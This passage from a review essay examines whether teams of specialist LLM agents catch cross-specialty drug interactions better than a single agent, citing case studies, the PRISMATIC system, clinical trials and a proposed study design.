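In one case, a 67-year-old woman on warfarin received trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that requires a lower warfarin dose, for a urinary infection. All four models in the study left the interaction in place when they wrote a plan straight away, but removed it by choosing another antibiotic when they had to list conflicts first. Adding specialists made no further difference.

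The results were similar for a man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and a new irregular heartbeat. His original plan contained no drug–drug interactions. Across the four models, the plans written straight away introduced seven, those from a single agent that listed conflicts first introduced three, and those from the teams introduced two.

A team of agents helped most clearly in a case where cardiology and surgery conflicted. A man with a recent heart stent needed an urgent lung operation. Continuing the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel risked bleeding, but stopping it risked a clot in the stent. Using Mistral, the team covered 5.5 of the six recommended actions, while a single agent covered three. Teams using the other models did much worse.

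Wu and colleagues conclude that a single agent performs as well as a team, but four cases are too few to settle this, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the errors were omissions, which the paper says clinicians also make without decision support. This is a reason to suspect that models and clinicians miss the same things, although their omissions could still differ.

An earlier, abandoned design is more informative about gaps between specialties. Each specialist agent wrote its own medication plan, and the system merged the plans before looking for conflicts. Dividing the work this way produced oversized teams, unnecessary drugs and a greater risk of the conflicts it was supposed to prevent, though the paper gives no figures. In the final design, one agent checks the whole plan for conflicts before it calls in any specialist.

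*PRISMATIC* (Ling, Lu and Chen, 2026) divides the work by task instead of by specialty. One agent writes a prescription, another checks it for drug interactions, wrong doses and conflicts with the patient's conditions, and a third looks for untreated problems and duplicate drugs. With GPT-4o in every role, 98.2% of the prescriptions contained no known interaction. Without the safety agent, the figure fell to 79.0%, below the 89.1% that GPT-4o reached on its own with a simple prompt.

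This measure favours prescriptions with fewer drugs, and a prescription with none would score perfectly. On average, the full system prescribed only 57% of the drugs that the patients' real doctors had chosen. The measure also counts interactions only in the system's own prescriptions, so it doesn't test how well the system detects interactions in prescriptions written by others.

Whether a team of specialist agents has the same gaps as a team of human specialists depends largely on what each agent sees. If each agent sees only the drugs from its own specialty, the coordinator has to check every pair that crosses specialties. Showing every agent all ten drugs avoids this problem, but agents built on the same model probably still share most of their errors, because telling a model that it is a cardiologist doesn't give it new facts. A different model or a human would probably add more than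 another agent built on the same model.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have measured how many planted interactions a team of specialist agents detects compared with a single reviewer. One experiment could measure this, along with how much the models' findings overlap with those of humans. Researchers would prepare regimens with known conflicts, some within one specialty and some between two, along with harmless regimens. Human specialists, a pharmacist, a conventional checker, a single model and a team of agents would each review all the regimens separately. The results would show which reviewers found each conflict and how many false alarms each raised.

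The conflicts should come partly from reports of patients harmed by a combination that nobody had flagged. These reports would be a better source than records of what pharmacists caught, although they would still miss harm that nobody connected with the drugs.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the true share of human misses that the model also misses is 25%. To estimate this to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers would need this many conflicts that humans missed:

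1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288

If humans miss 30% of conflicts, the study needs to include 960 conflicts in total. The Singapore study had 91 errors of all kinds, and its pharmacists missed about half of them when working alone.

### What the checker needs to know

A cross-specialty checker needs the complete drug list, including drugs from hospitals and anything the patient buys without a prescription. A complete list is often easier to get in tests than in practice. In 33 of the 40 Singapore cases, staff had already compared the prescribed drugs with what the patient actually takes (medication reconciliation). When a list is incomplete, the checker should report that drugs may be missing. Wang and colleagues note that earlier tests did not specifically examine whether models detect and request missing safety information.

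The checker also needs the reason the patient takes each drug, or it may recommend stopping the wrong one, as the NHS model did with methotrexate. A record of risks that a doctor has already accepted would also help. If the cardiologist has written that she knows about an interaction and is checking the patient's potassium every week, another warning about it is a false alarm.

Finally, the checker needs to know who prescribed each drug. *Strategies and Tools for Supporting the Appropriateness of Drug Use* describes general practitioners as most older people's main contact with health care, but specialists often add or stop drugs without consulting them. A general practitioner who receives a warning may therefore not know why the drug was prescribed or whom to ask.

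### Who acts on the warning

When treatments from two specialties conflict, it isn't obvious who should resolve the conflict. If a knee treatment conflicts with a heart drug, for example, the surgeon would hesitate to stop the drug, and the cardiologist doesn't treat knees. If software warns both of them, each may leave the problem to the other.

A warning about a new prescription should probably go to the doctor who is adding the drug, such as the surgeon in the case of the woman with the bad knee. That doctor knows what the drug is for and can choose an alternative before the patient starts it. If the patient already takes both drugs, a pharmacist or general practitioner could contact the specialists and agree on a change with them.

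Clinicians may not act on a model's advice even when it is good. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts rated most of the model's advice as safe, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of the 1,000 reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%.

Doctors were much more receptive to a pharmacist in their own team. In a randomised trial in haematology and oncology clinics, doctors implemented 95% of the pharmacist's 588 recommendations (Alabbasi, Green and colleagues, *Role of a designated pharmacist in reducing adverse drug reaction*). The patients and the advice were too different for a direct comparison with the Kenyan trial. But a pharmacist can ask why the doctor chose a drug and adapt the recommendation to the answer.

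A hospital could send the model's warnings to a pharmacist, who would check them and contact the right prescriber. This would work only if the model raised few false alarms. If it raised as many as ChatGPT-5 did in Ceylan and colleagues' intensive-care study, a pharmacist with 20 patients would have about 140 alerts to check, and about 15 of them would match a serious interaction in UpToDate.
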